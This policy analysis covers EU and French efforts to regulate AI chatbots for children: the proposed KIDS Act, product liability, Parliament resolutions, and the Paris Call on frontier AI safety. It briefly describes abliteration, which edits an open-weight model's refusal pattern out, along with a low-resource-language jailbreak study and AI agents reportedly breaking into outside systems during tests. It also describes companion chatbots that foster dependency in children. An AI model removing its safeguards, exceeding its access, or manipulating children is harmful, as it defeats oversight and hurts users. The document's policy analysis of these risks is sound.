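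Under prior authorisation, Inès could not use the app until an authority had approved it. Examiners would run the 90-day simulation themselves instead of reading the company's account of it. They might approve the app for over-16s only, or on condition that Léo sends no messages at night. The decision would rest with people who do not profit from it, but they would be no better than the company at detecting slow harm, because they would have the same simulations and the same shortage of long trials. An authority could partly solve this by approving the app for a year and renewing the approval only if data from real users looked acceptable.

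### The objections

Companies have good reason to complain that "likely to create emotional dependencies" is vague. They would have to predict when attachment will become dependency, a distinction that psychologists also find hard to make, and a mistake could be expensive. A cautious company might make its chatbot too cold to help an upset child. But a precise list of forbidden phrases would be easy to evade. Article 9 offers a possible compromise by combining a general rule on compulsive use with a list of examples. Parliament and the Council could add a similar list to Article 14, beginning with pleading, claims to have missed the child and attempts to keep her from her friends.

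Critics say the definitions are too broad. The lawyer Peter Caddock warned in Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026) that companies whose services are not aimed at children could also face new duties. He is right, but this breadth is largely intentional, because children also confide in general products. Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, and in the YouGov survey 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. A definition can also be too narrow. In Britain, according to the law firm CMS, critics say that a ban aimed at chatbots with a mainly sexual or romantic purpose would miss general companion apps that can also foster dependency. A broad definition with modest duties is probably safer than a narrow one that companies can escape by changing their marketing. Still, lawmakers could reasonably exempt a bank's help desk or a museum guide that keeps to its subject.

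The most serious objection is to age checks, because they also affect adults. Agustín Reyna, the director of the European Consumer Organisation, told The New York Times that age verification was "not a silver bullet" and raised serious privacy concerns. Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, told Reuters that collecting so much identity data, including records linking children to their parents, would attract cybercriminals.

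The Commission responds that its own age-verification app, due by the end of 2026, tells a service only whether the user is old enough. It also says chatbots would have more freedom in how they check age than social networks, which would have to verify the age of everyone who opens a new account. A senior EU official told reporters that chatbots and games could use looser "age assurance", which infers age from signs such as a user's behaviour or bank card.

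A chatbot company could also avoid age checks by giving every user the children's version. Few would want to, because adults would lose the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Under the rule, an engineer who wants ChatGPT to remember her project from one week to the next would first have to satisfy OpenAI that she was an adult. OpenAI might infer this without her noticing, but only by analysing her conversations. If it asked for proof, tens of millions of Europeans would have to provide it for a feature they already use. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting the memory rule to personal and emotional matters, though that would bring back the difficulty of separating those remarks from others.

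Small companies are exempt from monitoring, which gives them less reason to complain, but the exemption is hard to justify for AI companions. Monitoring is the only test that follows large numbers of real children over months, and a company with 40 employees can harm as many children as its app can reach. An exemption based on the number of young users would fit the risk better than one based on staff. Governments could also pay for a shared set of simulated children so that start-ups would not have to build their own.

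CCIA Europe also argues that the proposal weakens protection by duplicating other laws. One companion app could fall under the KIDS Act, the AI Act, data protection law and consumer law, and the Commission is preparing a further law on manipulative design, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 34(7) calls on the authorities to coordinate. Duplication is a real problem, but there is fairly little to duplicate on emotional dependency, because the EU had no law written specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service in May.

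### The timetable after September

In early December 2026 the KIDS Act was an early-stage proposal. The Commission took public comments until 26 November and was to summarise them for Parliament and the Council (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). Both must support the Act for it to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

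In Parliament, the member in charge of a bill, called the rapporteur, drafts amendments. Committees vote on them, then the full Parliament. Its 2025 votes suggest that many members will want a stricter age limit for companions than the Commission proposed. In the Council, a bill needs the votes of ministers from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, chaired the Council's meetings until the end of December. Lithuania was next, followed in July 2027 by Greece, which has its own plan to keep children off social media.

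France had already obtained much of what it wanted on social networks. The proposal sets a uniform age of 15 across the EU for opening an account alone. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* justifies the single age by the need to harmonise diverging national rules. The tier for 13- and 14-year-olds also resembles the French draft of 14 September.

The proposal would still let companies decide for themselves whether to release a chatbot, rather than requiring the authorisation that Macron called for in New York. France could seek an amendment putting an approved examiner in charge of the Article 14 risk assessment. Amending an article already under negotiation would be far quicker than starting a new law, but France has only about 15% of the EU's population and would need many allies.

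The Digital Services Act gives a rough idea of how long the KIDS Act could take. Parliament and the Council agreed on it 16 months after the Commission proposed it, and it applied in full after 38 months. At the same speed, negotiators would agree on the KIDS Act in January 2028, under Macron's successor, and it would apply in full from November 2029. Inès would be about 16 before it applied to Léo. The ban on nudification apps moved much faster, but hardly anyone opposed it, and it did not require adults to prove their age.

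## Renew Europe and other European politicians on harm from chatbots

On 10 November 2026, the day after Macron's interview, two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) held a seminar at the Parliament on who is responsible when a chatbot harms a child. Both belong to Renew Europe, the liberal group that includes Macron's party and holds about a tenth of the seats. The ban Macron called for would keep harmful products away from children. The seminar dealt with the related question of liability, or who pays once a child has been hurt.

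### The seminar of 10 November

The hosts were Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová from Slovakia and Michael McNamara from Ireland. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies in the United States after the death of her son Sewell, gave the main speech. According to Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), the European Commission also took part, and researchers from Trinity College Dublin presented a study of AI companions subtitled "Friendship without Boundaries".

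Cifrová Ostrihoňová focused on harm that develops slowly. She said a child who knows that a chatbot is a program may "still feel they owe it their time or affection". She wanted companies to test how their chatbots behave after weeks of conversation, which would set a rough minimum duration for the risk assessments in the proposed EU KIDS Act.

McNamara was concerned about evidence, because a parent may be able to read what a chatbot wrote to a child, but only the company knows how it designed the chatbot to respond to a lonely or distressed child. He said the people who made those choices "should be able to explain how they tested for those risks".

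Cifrová Ostrihoňová had also pressed the Commission on whether safeguards work across languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little digital text, such as Zulu, and GPT-4 complied with 79% of them in at least one of these languages. It complied much less often in languages with more text. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a regulator who tests a chatbot only in English or French still learns little about how it responds to a child writing in Slovak.

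The last gap was compensation. The Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025 and promised to assess whether a new one was needed. Renew wants that assessment to consider how easily families can get redress. Its account of the seminar includes no call to ban AI companions.

The seminar almost certainly followed Macron's interview by coincidence. The interview went online only the evening before, as La Télé reported, and the seminar had a speaker from the United States. Renew's account of the seminar does not mention Macron. Cifrová Ostrihoňová had raised Sewell's case in Parliament a year earlier, and in October 2025 she hosted a seminar on children and algorithms at which Renew Europe (2025) launched a position paper describing a "silent public health crisis". Macron and the group may still have influenced each other over that year.

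### Whom a European family can sue

Suppose a 12-year-old in Nantes asks a homework app how to light a damp barbecue. The app's chatbot recommends petrol, and he burns himself badly. His parents could use two kinds of law. Product liability makes even a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Fault liability, which each country sets for itself, makes anyone who causes harm through carelessness or a breach of duty pay for it.

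The EU revised its product liability rules in 2024. The old directive dates from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new Product Liability Directive expressly does, including AI systems that run on a company's own servers. It gives the family several possible defendants:

| Possible defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The company that made the app | If the app is defective |
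| The company that made the model inside it | If the defect comes from the model |
| The importer, or the maker's authorised representative in the EU | If the maker is outside the EU |
| A distributor | If it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| A company that substantially changes the product without the maker's control | As if it had made the product |
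| Volunteers who publish a free model non-commercially | Never, though a company that builds the model into a product is liable for that product |

The directive can cover a free chatbot, because it applies to software that a company supplies commercially, and supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts. The family could generally sue in France, where the injury happened, even if the company has its European base in Ireland.

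The new rules apply only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, regardless of when the injury happens. If the boy burns himself in 2027 using a 2025 version of the app, the old rules apply. But the directive's preamble treats a substantial update as a new product, and most chatbot makers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover the main services.

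### What the family must prove

The family has to prove that the child suffered a kind of damage the directive recognises, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. It does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

Damage includes death, physical injury and "medically recognised" harm to psychological health. A month of misery would count only if a doctor diagnosed a condition such as depression.

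Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and the preamble mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. This weakens the defence that the user broke the terms of use, which OpenAI used against the Raine family in California. A company also cannot use its terms to exclude its liability under the directive, although a court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault.

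The causal link is usually the hardest part to prove, and the directive helps families with it. If a family can show that its claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results. This largely answers McNamara's complaint, at least for families who go to court.

Presumptions also help the family, though the company can try to rebut them. A court presumes that a product is defective if the company refuses to hand over the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove and the family has shown that they are likely.

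The boy with the barbecue has a much stronger case than Inès, the invented 13-year-old in Lyon whose AI companion keeps her up past midnight:

| | The burned boy | Inès |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Burns clearly count | Lost sleep counts only if it leads to a recognised illness or injury |
| Defect | Strong, since people can expect a homework app not to recommend petrol | Uncertain, because no court has decided how attached a companion may make a child |
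| Causal link | The chat shows the advice minutes before the fire | Her parents would have to separate the companion's effect from school, friends and adolescence |

Inès's position would improve if the KIDS Act became law. A companion that begged her to stay would probably break Article 14. If a court treated that article as a mandatory safety rule, it would presume the companion defective. Her parents would still have to show that she had a recognised illness or injury and that it was linked to the companion.

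An older vaccine case suggests how judges might approach that link. A Frenchman developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a connection. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that national judges could accept serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, such as how soon the illness followed the vaccination and whether the patient or the family had any history of it. But judges could not automatically presume causation whenever a fixed list of such facts was present. A family with months of transcripts and a previously healthy child could therefore win without a scientific study of chatbots, though success would not be guaranteed.

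### Is bad advice a defective product?

A company might argue that its chatbot supplied information, and that information is not a product. The new directive's preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books. The company could also cite a 2021 judgment about an Austrian newspaper that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The article told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

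The comparison with a newspaper is weaker than it looks, because a person writes the advice a newspaper prints, and the paper and ink work whatever the column recommends. A chatbot composes the advice itself, so a dangerous answer is a fault in how the software works, just as a wrong turning is a fault in a navigation system. Lawmakers also deliberately included AI systems, and the protection would mean very little for chatbots if it did not cover their answers.

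Still, no EU court appears to have ruled on the point under the new directive, and the first companies to face such a claim will surely raise it. The argument is weakest against claims about design, because memory, flattery and messages at ten at night are features of a product, unlike a newspaper column.

In most countries, companies also keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. OpenAI could hardly use this defence for long conversations, since it has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in them.

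### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue under national fault rules. In France, the claimant has to prove a fault, damage and a causal link between them. In an AI case, a family may be able to prove that a company skipped a required test but not that skipping it led to a particular answer.

The proposal would have let a court presume that link. The family would first have had to show that the company breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the chatbot's answer, and that the answer caused the damage. Most chatbots fall outside the AI Act's "high-risk" category, and for those systems the presumption would have applied only if the judge found the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposed right to demand evidence covered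 only high-risk systems.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, in the same week as the Paris AI summit, because it saw no prospect of an agreement. The withdrawal makes fairly little difference to a child with burns or diagnosed depression, because the Product Liability Directive offers similar help without requiring proof of fault. It matters more to a family whose child suffered harm that national law recognises but the directive does not, such as humiliation without a diagnosed illness, or to a family that wants to sue a school for choosing a chatbot carelessly.

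Politicians from several groups want the Commission to try again or at least to close the gaps in the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialist Brando Benifei and the Green Kim van Sparrentak among those who had pointed to such gaps. Their immediate concern was AI agents that had reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. A new liability law could help injured children too, but legislators might easily write one for hacked businesses and leave out psychological harm.

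The Commission's Henna Virkkunen took the opposite view at a summit in Dublin in October, where, according to Jahangir, she repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. The Act does not compensate anyone, however. Its fines go to public budgets, and a family that wants money for a child's treatment has to sue under another law.

Liability also has limits that no directive can remove. It applies only after an injury, and a start-up with 40 employees may have no money to pay damages. It can deter a large company from careless design, but it would push a company to remove a profitable feature only if the company expected families to notice the harm, sue and win, whereas a ban does not depend on these conditions.

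### The Parliament's vote of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, the day the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, the Parliament adopted a resolution on how social media and the online environment affect young people. The vote was 395 to 136, with 80 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament pushes for ban on addictive online content* (2026). Like the Parliament's 2025 resolution on minors, the resolution does not bind the Commission.

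MEPs wanted to ban the most addictive design practices. They also asked for age checks that do not collect or keep personal data, and for a "youth mode" without targeted advertising. Most of this concerns social networks. The request most relevant to chatbots, according to Renew Europe's *Parliament backs stronger protection and a better online environment for young people* (2026), is for reviews of how AI products affect children and young people before companies release them.

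Renew takes credit for that request, which resembles the "pre-certification" Macron described seven weeks later. But Renew's summary does not mention a power to refuse a product, and without that power the reviews would not amount to prior authorisation.

The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider personal liability for serious and persistent breaches of the Digital Services Act's rules on minors. Executives could respond more to the threat of paying personally than to a fine on the company. But those rules very probably do not cover a private conversation with ChatGPT, so the proposal would mainly affect the heads of social networks.

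The Parliament's demands changed over the year before Macron spoke:

| Date | Text | Vote | Main demand on age or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Resolution on protecting minors online | 483 to 92, 86 abstentions | Minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, or 13 with a parent's consent |
| 26 February 2026 | Opinion for the later resolution | – | Minimum age of 16 for social media unless parents agree, and no access under 13 |
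| 14 July 2026 | Culture committee's report | 17 to 3, 4 abstentions | Ethical standards for AI companions |
| 17 September 2026 | Resolution on young people online | 395 to 136, 80 abstentions | Reviews of AI products before release |

The first two rows come from the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* and *MEPs Approve Opinion on EU Digital Age Limits* (2026). In describing the September text, The Brussels Times and Renew mention age checks but no minimum age, and Renew complains that public debate has focused too much on age limits. The Parliament may still support the limit it backed in 2025, since the two resolutions had different subjects and MEPs can still add an age limit for companions to the KIDS Act.

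### Where the other groups stand

The EPP, the largest group in the European Parliament, proposes in *Let's make the Internet safe for our children* (2025) that under-16s should need a parent's consent to register on social media or video platforms. Its negotiator, Dóra Dávid, said that "self-regulation hasn't worked" and asked how much longer Europe would wait. She was talking about social media a year before the Paris charter, but her argument applies equally well to the charter.

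Sandro Ruotolo, the Italian Socialist who drafted the resolution of September 2026, argued that responsibility lies first with those who design the platforms (Magenta, 2026). CADE's *European Parliament committee calls for stronger online protections for children* reports that his committee's text also dealt with AI companions that simulate friendship. According to Tamim's *Impact of Social Media and the Online Environment on Young People*, an earlier draft named chatbots among the systems that expose young people to bias, manipulation and loss of privacy, and asked that enforcement of the AI Act take this into account.

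The EPP and the Socialists could agree on a law that requires a parent's consent and also places a duty on the designer. They would probably disagree about a companion chatbot that is safe by design but lacks a parent's approval, or one that a parent has approved but that still makes a child dependent.

The Greens have long worked on the design of online services. Van Sparrentak drafted a resolution against addictive online services that the Parliament adopted in December 2023 by 545 votes to 12, well before AI companions were a major issue in Brussels. The resolution concerned features such as endless scrolling, but the same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that pleads with a child to stay. Diana Riba i Giner negotiated the 2026 text for the Greens, and Carolina Morace did so for the Left.

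Three groups sit to the right of the EPP: the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe (which includes France's National Rally), and Europe of Sovereign Nations. Tamim lists a negotiator for each, but The Brussels Times and Renew don't quote the negotiators or report how the groups' members voted. Renew and the groups to its left have only about 310 seats, so dozens of the 395 votes must have come from the EPP or members further right.

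### Few direct reactions to Macron

Other politicians seem to have said very little in direct response to Macron's sentence about banning AI. The early reports in La Télé and Hürriyet Daily News include no reply from the Commission, a French minister, the French opposition or another EU government. Both came out within a day, too soon for a considered answer, but no prominent endorsement or rebuttal appears to have followed by early December.

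There are several likely reasons. Macron had not presented a bill, so nobody had to vote on his idea or fund it. The National Assembly was busy with the budget. The expert report, the charter and the Paris Call all appeared within about a day of the interview, and each gave politicians something more definite to discuss.

The Commission had even less need to respond, because it had already proposed its own rules. Virkkunen's remark about "human friends", which Euractiv reported, came almost eight weeks before Macron's interview. The remark shows that the Commission shared his concern about dependency, but it is not evidence that the Commission accepted a ban wherever there is a risk.

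French parties may divide as they did in the summer, when left-wing deputies challenged the social media ban before the Constitutional Council. Those deputies could raise the same objections to an age limit for chatbots, though less easily to a ban on a design feature. In Brussels, governments and parties will have to take a position when they negotiate Article 14 of the KIDS Act, even if they never comment on the interview.

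## The leaders' meeting of 9 November and the Paris Call

On the day of the Les Echos interview, Macron chaired a meeting about frontier models that ended in a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call. The declaration doesn't include a ban or mention children. It is still relevant to his call for a ban because he had just told Les Echos that children and security belonged in one framework, and OpenAI, one of the signatories, runs a chatbot that many children use.

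### Who took part

Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée, with leaders and company heads joining by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight other countries as participants: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. They included the prime ministers Mark Carney of Canada and Andy Burnham of the United Kingdom. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

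Seven AI companies attended: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Sakana AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part in person or by video. If each organisation and company sent one person, they and the leaders made up fewer than half of the 50 or so participants. The rest included campaigners and researchers, such as the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported that Macron was inviting European specialists under an initiative called "Global Tech Thinkers".

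The German news agency dpa reported that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union. The absence is surprising because the EU makes the rules on frontier models for France, Finland and the Netherlands, and Macron told Les Echos the same day that he would "advance European regulation".

### The three priorities

After the meeting, Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone) on three priorities, in a post that Stanciuc reproduces:

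- better evaluation of the most advanced models' risks, done independently and in public
- better sharing of alerts after a serious incident
- making the developers of these models take responsibility

These priorities are tasks for governments and companies, and they don't match one to one with the three dangers in the interview, which were dangers to children, democratic security and national security. Independent evaluation could help with any of the three, but Macron's priorities cover only the most advanced models, so they would not apply to a talking toy that runs on a small model.

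"From everyone" was also an exaggeration, because the United States did not sign even though Bessent took part. The third priority is softer in French than in some translations. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that the participants agreed to "hold the developers of those models accountable", which suggests penalties. Macron's verb, "responsabiliser", can simply mean making people aware of their responsibilities.

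### From Hiroshima to Évian

The signatories present the Call as a continuation of earlier work. The oldest effort they name is the G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. They also name the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep the risks below that point. The Paris Call has no equivalent commitment, so it is weaker than the Seoul commitments on this point.

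The direct forerunner was a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, where leaders met the heads of AI companies. A list published by the University of Toronto (2026) gives the lunch's theme as the "safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI and includes Donald Trump among the expected participants. According to Digi.no's *Macron*, Macron said afterwards that several democratic powers, which he did not name, would start building a platform for common AI standards. Altman, also there, asked governments not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his. Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* reports that Macron warned of "non-cooperation between democracies".

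At Évian, the G7 leaders called for a safer digital space for minors, with AI suited to the user's age and coordinated measures against AI-made child sexual abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They also favoured common rules over isolated national ones. That summit covered both frontier models and children. In November, Macron again gave each subject its own text, the Paris Call one evening and the children's charter the next.

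The other efforts the Call names are a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September and an appeal titled "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It omits the declaration from Macron's Paris summit of February 2025.

### What the signatories promised

The Call has three main commitments, each made up of several promises. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the wording, which ranges from "commit" to "recognize the value".

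| Promise | Who makes it | Firm or qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation** | | |
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers and developers | Firm, but with no deadline |
| Publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All | Firm for "non-sensitive" findings |
| **Responsibility** | | |
| Ensure compliance with national safety standards, with official oversight and independent evaluation | All | Firm, where such standards exist |
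| Make clear in law who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | Qualified: they "recognize the need" |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Firm |
| Support testing by outside evaluators | Developers | Qualified: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Have mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Firm, for operations "within their control" |
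| Deal with the removal of safeguards | Developers | Qualified: they "acknowledge the risk" |
| Set up internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | Qualified: they are "committed to working on" it |
| **Alerts** | | |
| Share information on serious incidents | Governments and companies | Qualified: they "recognize the value" |
| Create a joint mechanism for cooperation | Governments and companies | Qualified: "exploring whether" it would help |
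| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | Firm, for concerns about "systemic risks" |

#### Comparable tests

The common framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. Companies already test for many of these dangers, but in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

Suppose two companies each test a model that breaks into a test computer in 10% of attempts. The first gives its model one attempt and reports a success rate of 10%. The second allows ten attempts, counts the test as a success if any of them works, and reports about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think the second model was far more dangerous. A standard format could require every company to state the number of attempts.

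The exception for sensitive findings is reasonable, since nobody should publish the details of how a model helped design a pathogen. But the signatories did not say who decides what is sensitive, and a company may be tempted to call a result sensitive when it is merely embarrassing.

#### Standards and outside testing

The strongest sentence in the Call commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds fairly little in the EU, where the AI Act already requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. In a country with no such standards, companies have nothing to comply with until the government sets or recognises some.

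The same sentence includes a promise of "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, the developers promise to support outside evaluators only in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" and "where appropriate", a condition that Macron's first priority did not include. A company that already invites outsiders to test some of its models could therefore say it had kept its word without changing anything. Since the Call isn't legally binding, no court will decide which sentence prevails, and companies will probably follow the more lenient one.

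#### Switching a model off

The promise of shutdown mechanisms covers training and internal use as well as public release. This matters because a company may use a powerful model itself for months before selling it.

Stopping a model that runs only on the company's servers is simple in principle. The company ends the programs that run it and cancels its passwords and keys to other systems. An AI agent that has started programs elsewhere is harder to stop, because someone has to find those programs first. The company can't switch off a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both release such models, known as open-weight models, so "within their control" excludes a good part of what they make.

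The developers promised to have an off switch but did not say when they would use it. A full shutdown would also be a poor tool for protecting children. OpenAI would be very unlikely to turn off ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people because it had encouraged one teenager to harm himself. The Call also lists "restrictions" among the mechanisms, and these could be more useful. A company that could disable memory or role play for minors within an hour could respond to a fault without withdrawing the whole product.

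In the Call, the developers also acknowledge the problem of "abliteration" in open-weight models. Chat models learn during training to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers found in 2024 that in many models this refusal depends largely on one pattern of internal activity. Someone who has downloaded a model can find this pattern by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the model to prevent the pattern from occurring. The edited model still writes fluently but rarely refuses. Hugging Face, one of the signatories, runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, including many altered in this way. The developers promised no particular action against abliteration, and they also want to keep the benefits of open models for research.

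#### Alerts and whistleblowers

The promise on alerts is weaker than Macron's summary of it. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they agreed only that better sharing would be valuable and that they should explore whether a joint mechanism would help.

They are thinking of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". In a control incident, a model acts outside the limits its operators set, as when AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies need to agree on how to classify such incidents before they can share alerts about them. If one company reports every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment and another reports only successful attempts, the first will look more dangerous even though it is more careful.

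Governments made a firm promise to give whistleblowers, meaning employees and others with reasonable grounds for concern, a secure channel to report it without fear of dismissal or prosecution. This is not very new for France, Finland and the Netherlands, since the EU's AI Office opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. The promise covers only systemic risks. An engineer who knows that her company's AI companion keeps 13-year-olds awake past midnight might not qualify unless she could show that the problem was large enough to count as systemic.

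### What the Call could do for children

The signatories say they want to protect "citizens, businesses and institutions". That includes children, but none of the dangers the Call singles out is specific to them. The Call doesn't mention emotional dependency or sexual images, although Black Forest Labs makes image generators.

A few of the promises could still help protect children indirectly. The developers' duty to disclose known risks has no exception for risks to minors. If a company's tests show that its safeguards weaken after two hours of conversation with a simulated teenager, it should disclose this. The promise to comply with national safety standards isn't limited to security. If a government wrote a standard on how frontier models must treat children, it could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to respect it. But France would need the EU's agreement to impose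 such a standard on ChatGPT.

The promise on liability is less useful to families because it concerns "large-scale damages". It would not help the parents of one child who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice.

There were practical reasons to leave children out of the Call. Governments that disagree about age limits can still agree that a model should not help anyone build a biological weapon, and the tests for the two kinds of harm have little in common. The groups of countries also differ. Of the 18 states in the coalition behind the children's charter, only Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands signed the Call. Spain and Kenya, which chaired the coalition's launch with France, did not.

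But the separation also means the Call cannot be the framework Macron described to Les Echos, which was supposed to cover all three dangers. It better fits his other remark that France and its partners were creating "the beginnings of frontier AI regulation".

### Six governments or nine?

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states, but the Dutch government's page lists nine.

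| | Canadian page, 9 November | Dutch page, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | The seven at the meeting, plus Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |
| Where the signatories want urgent results | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same, plus verification |

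The Dutch list is the later of the two. Canada last changed its page on the evening of 9 November, Ottawa time, with a note that the declaration was open to new endorsements and "being updated". The Dutch government published its version late the next morning. Stanciuc still counted six countries and ten companies that evening, but she was probably relying on the Canadian list.

Nine is therefore probably the better count. The nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so a Dutch official could have copied the attendance list by mistake. The company names make this less likely, since the Dutch list includes Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, which were not among the seven companies at the meeting, and omits Sakana AI, which was. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or someone may have left it out by mistake. Neither the company nor the French government appears to have explained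 its absence from the list.

The wording also differs slightly. Canada's version lacks the word "verification", which appears in both the Élysée's English text and the Dutch version. Canada seems to have posted its page about an hour before the Élysée did, so it probably used a slightly earlier draft. The added word is significant because, in arms control, verification means checking that others are keeping their promises. But the signatories did not say who would do the checking or who would be checked.

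### Britain's change of position and the G20

If the Dutch list is right, Britain's signature is a change from February 2025, when Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration at Macron's Paris summit. A British government spokesperson said then that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The Paris Call is mostly about national security, which removes much of that objection. It also has far fewer signatories than the 2025 declaration, which had 60 or more.

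The signatory governments said fairly little about the Call itself. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that Burnham thanked Macron for advancing international cooperation on AI. *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reported the same evening that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, which it chairs in 2027.

Burnham had already announced that plan in September. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, he said he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek agreement on common global principles and standards, B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).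 EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says the proposed agreement, named the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

These points closely match the Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms, alerts and outside evaluation, so the Compact could bring the Call's ideas to a much larger group. The G20 consists of the EU, the African Union and 19 countries, including the United States and China. It cannot pass laws, and it works by consensus, so Britain may have to accept wording even weaker than "where appropriate" to get every member's agreement.

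The plan was still vague in early December. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, had asked whether the presidency would prioritise the security of AI systems, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The foreign office minister Chris Elmore answered on 27 November that the government would give full details after the G20's Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

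Britain also intends to seek an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback is that the Paris Call's signatories promised to comply with national standards, and Britain would be postponing the law that could set them.

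### Who stayed out

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and none of them appears to have given a public reason.

The American decision not to sign is unsurprising given Trump's position. At talks with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Paris Call is voluntary, but its signatories agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and on oversight by national authorities. An administration opposed to global regulation could easily object to both. Still, Trump spoke about regulation in general, some ten days after the Paris meeting, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of why Bessent did not sign.

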